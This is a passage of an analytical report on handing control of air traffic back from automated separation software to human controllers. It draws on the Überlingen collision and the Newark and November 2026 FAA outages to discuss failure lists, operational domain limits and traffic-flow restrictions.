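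By Diedrich's averages, an aircraft takes about 17 seconds to begin a visible change of level, which would have left 26 seconds for the rest of the manoeuvre. Two minutes would have been tight but much better. Karlsruhe had that warning, but a telephone fault kept it from getting through.

The first lesson is that a handback message should list lost functions in terms of the controller's work. "No conflict alerts on this screen, no direct telephone lines, use 7 NM" would show the controller what to do differently, while "Module 4 unavailable" would be little use. The list should stay on the screen because a controller returning from a break also needs it.

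Someone also has to check the combined effect of changes to the service. A controller can manage for a while when only one thing is missing, such as the telephones, an alert or a colleague. Each change that night may have looked acceptable to the person responsible for it, but together they removed most of the ways to catch a mistake. The retired controllers in Edwards and Lee's study described problems compounding in the same way.

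Überlingen also weakens the case for treating light traffic as an easy condition, because only a few aircraft were involved. ARGOS would start its fully automated mode on quiet nights, when it is tempting to reduce staff and schedule maintenance. Its ODD should probably exclude nights when technicians are working on the conflict alert, the telephones or the radar.

### When the controller loses the screen too

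Handback depends on the controller having a radar picture and a radio. On 28 April 2025, controllers handling approaches to Newark airport, near New York, lost both for up to about 90 seconds. Another outage of about 90 seconds followed early on 9 May.

In 2024, the FAA moved the Newark controllers to Philadelphia, where their radar data arrived over telecommunications lines from New York. A line failed, and the backup did not take over immediately. An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers just over 6 NM in 90 seconds, and controllers often keep aircraft only 3 NM apart near an airport.

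If an automated sector lost the surveillance and communication systems that the software and the controller both depend on, handing back control would not help, because the controller would have no means to take over. This would be worse than a failure of the automation alone. Aircraft would have to rely on the instructions they already had, on TCAS, and on any neighbouring unit that could still see and reach them.

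Ensured separation is the best protection against an outage. A sector that passes Mallard's 15-minute radio check should easily get through a 90-second outage. Outages are harder to handle near an airport, where aircraft are often on temporary headings and need another instruction within a minute or two.

Several controllers took leave because of stress after the outage, and Newark was already short of staff. In May, the FAA limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour while it repaired the lines and the airport finished work on a runway. The 90-second outage thus contributed to weeks of reduced capacity, partly because the fallback was a small group of controllers who could not easily be replaced.

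A larger failure came on 13 November 2026, when a flood of data on the FAA's telecommunications network disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the agency's 22 en-route centres. Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) puts the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The attempts came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites.

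Some radar feeds and frequencies kept working during the outage, and all of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Neighbouring centres normally help each other when equipment fails, but most of them had the same problem at the same time. A plan that sends a failed sector's traffic to a neighbouring centre needs to account for whether both use the same network.

The FAA blamed its old network and ruled out SMART, which does not feed the air traffic control system. *US Senate Dems call for pause on router installation* (News From The States, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats pointed to the router and to thousands of similar installations still to come. Both explanations may be partly right, since new equipment can start a fault that an old network fails to contain. The FAA and L3Harris were still looking for the root cause when the statement came out. *US Senate panel knocks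 Transportation secretary after November flight freeze* (News From The States, 2026) reports that senators questioned Duffy about it on 2 December.

Überlingen, Newark and the November outage all happened during or after a planned change to equipment or its location. Maintenance should also be listed as an exit from an ODD, alongside the storms and broken equipment that designers tend to include. It has the advantage that its date is known ahead of time.

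### How far these cases carry over

These failures show that particular chains of events are possible, but none involved an AI system separating aircraft, so they cannot show how often such a system would fail or how well a controller would take over from it. The accounts of the sequence of events at Überlingen and in the UK failure are quite reliable because investigators had recordings, system logs and interviews. The account of Newark here has weaker support because it rests on statements by officials.

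A single failure is weak evidence of how often even the same equipment will fail. The UK software had been in service for about five years when it failed. If such failures happen at random at a steady rate, one failure in five years is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with rates from about one a year to one every 200 years.

The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators study failures that caused deaths or major disruption. Control centres lose a radar feed or a telephone line on many other days, and staff cope without anyone writing a long report. To learn how often staff cope, a provider would have to record the uneventful failures as well.

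The cases probably make taking over from automation look easier than it would be, because the controllers at Zurich and Newark were already controlling the traffic by hand and knew at least some of it. A controller who had been supervising ARGOS would have to learn the traffic first. However, well-designed automation could leave the aircraft safely separated for several minutes, which nobody had arranged at Überlingen.

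### Reducing traffic before and after a handback

If controllers cannot handle all the traffic by hand, the remaining option is to reduce it. Planners can delay departures, send flights around a sector or cap their level so that they pass underneath it. Once aircraft are in the air, controllers can increase the spacing between them, slow them down or put them in a holding pattern.

The number of flights in a sector depends on how many enter per hour, $\lambda$, and how long each takes to cross, $T$:

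$$N = \lambda T$$

A sector with 24 flights and a crossing time of 25 minutes receives about 58 flights an hour. If forecasters expect a storm at 15:00 and the provider wants no more than 15 flights in the sector when the automation returns control to human controllers, only 36 flights an hour may enter.

If all the flights come from airports an hour away, delaying departures does not reduce traffic in the sector for the first hour. The number of flights then falls from 24 to 15 over the next 25 minutes. Planners would therefore have to act by 13:35, 85 minutes before the handback. They could realistically do so for a forecast line of storms, but not for a storm that grows across a route in 20 minutes or a failed radar feed.

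The same delay limits what a ground stop can do after a failure. On 13 November, the FAA halted departures at about 3:30 p.m. with 3,500 aircraft in the air. If each flight lasted two hours and departures had been evenly spread, half of those aircraft would still have been flying an hour later. The FAA was right to stop departures because this kept the problem from growing, but controllers still had to guide every aircraft already in the air to a landing.

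For sudden failures, the provider has to rely on its normal traffic limit. That limit should reflect how much traffic controllers could handle with the equipment still working, which may be less than they handle on an ordinary day. At 480 knots, 96 aircraft spaced 5 NM apart pass a given point each hour. At the 7 NM required at Zurich that night, the number falls to 69. A provider that based its limit on manual control with fully working radar would have admitted too many flights for the radar it had.

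Early restrictions disrupt flights unnecessarily when the storm goes elsewhere. In the example, each hour of restriction delays or reroutes about 22 flights, and airlines would soon object if most warnings were false. Planners could start with a smaller cut and increase it as the forecast becomes more certain. Delaying a flight before takeoff is also much cheaper than holding it in the air, so a small early cut may be worth making even when the handback is unlikely.

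Restrictions should end gradually too. The FAA lifted the November stop at 8:15 p.m., nearly five hours after it began. Operators cancelled about 12,460 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. If every delayed flight leaves as soon as the equipment works again, the sector could receive its heaviest traffic of the day while people are still checking that the repair has held. Raising the entry rate in steps would be safer, as would keeping it at the manual limit until the automation has run for a while without another fault.
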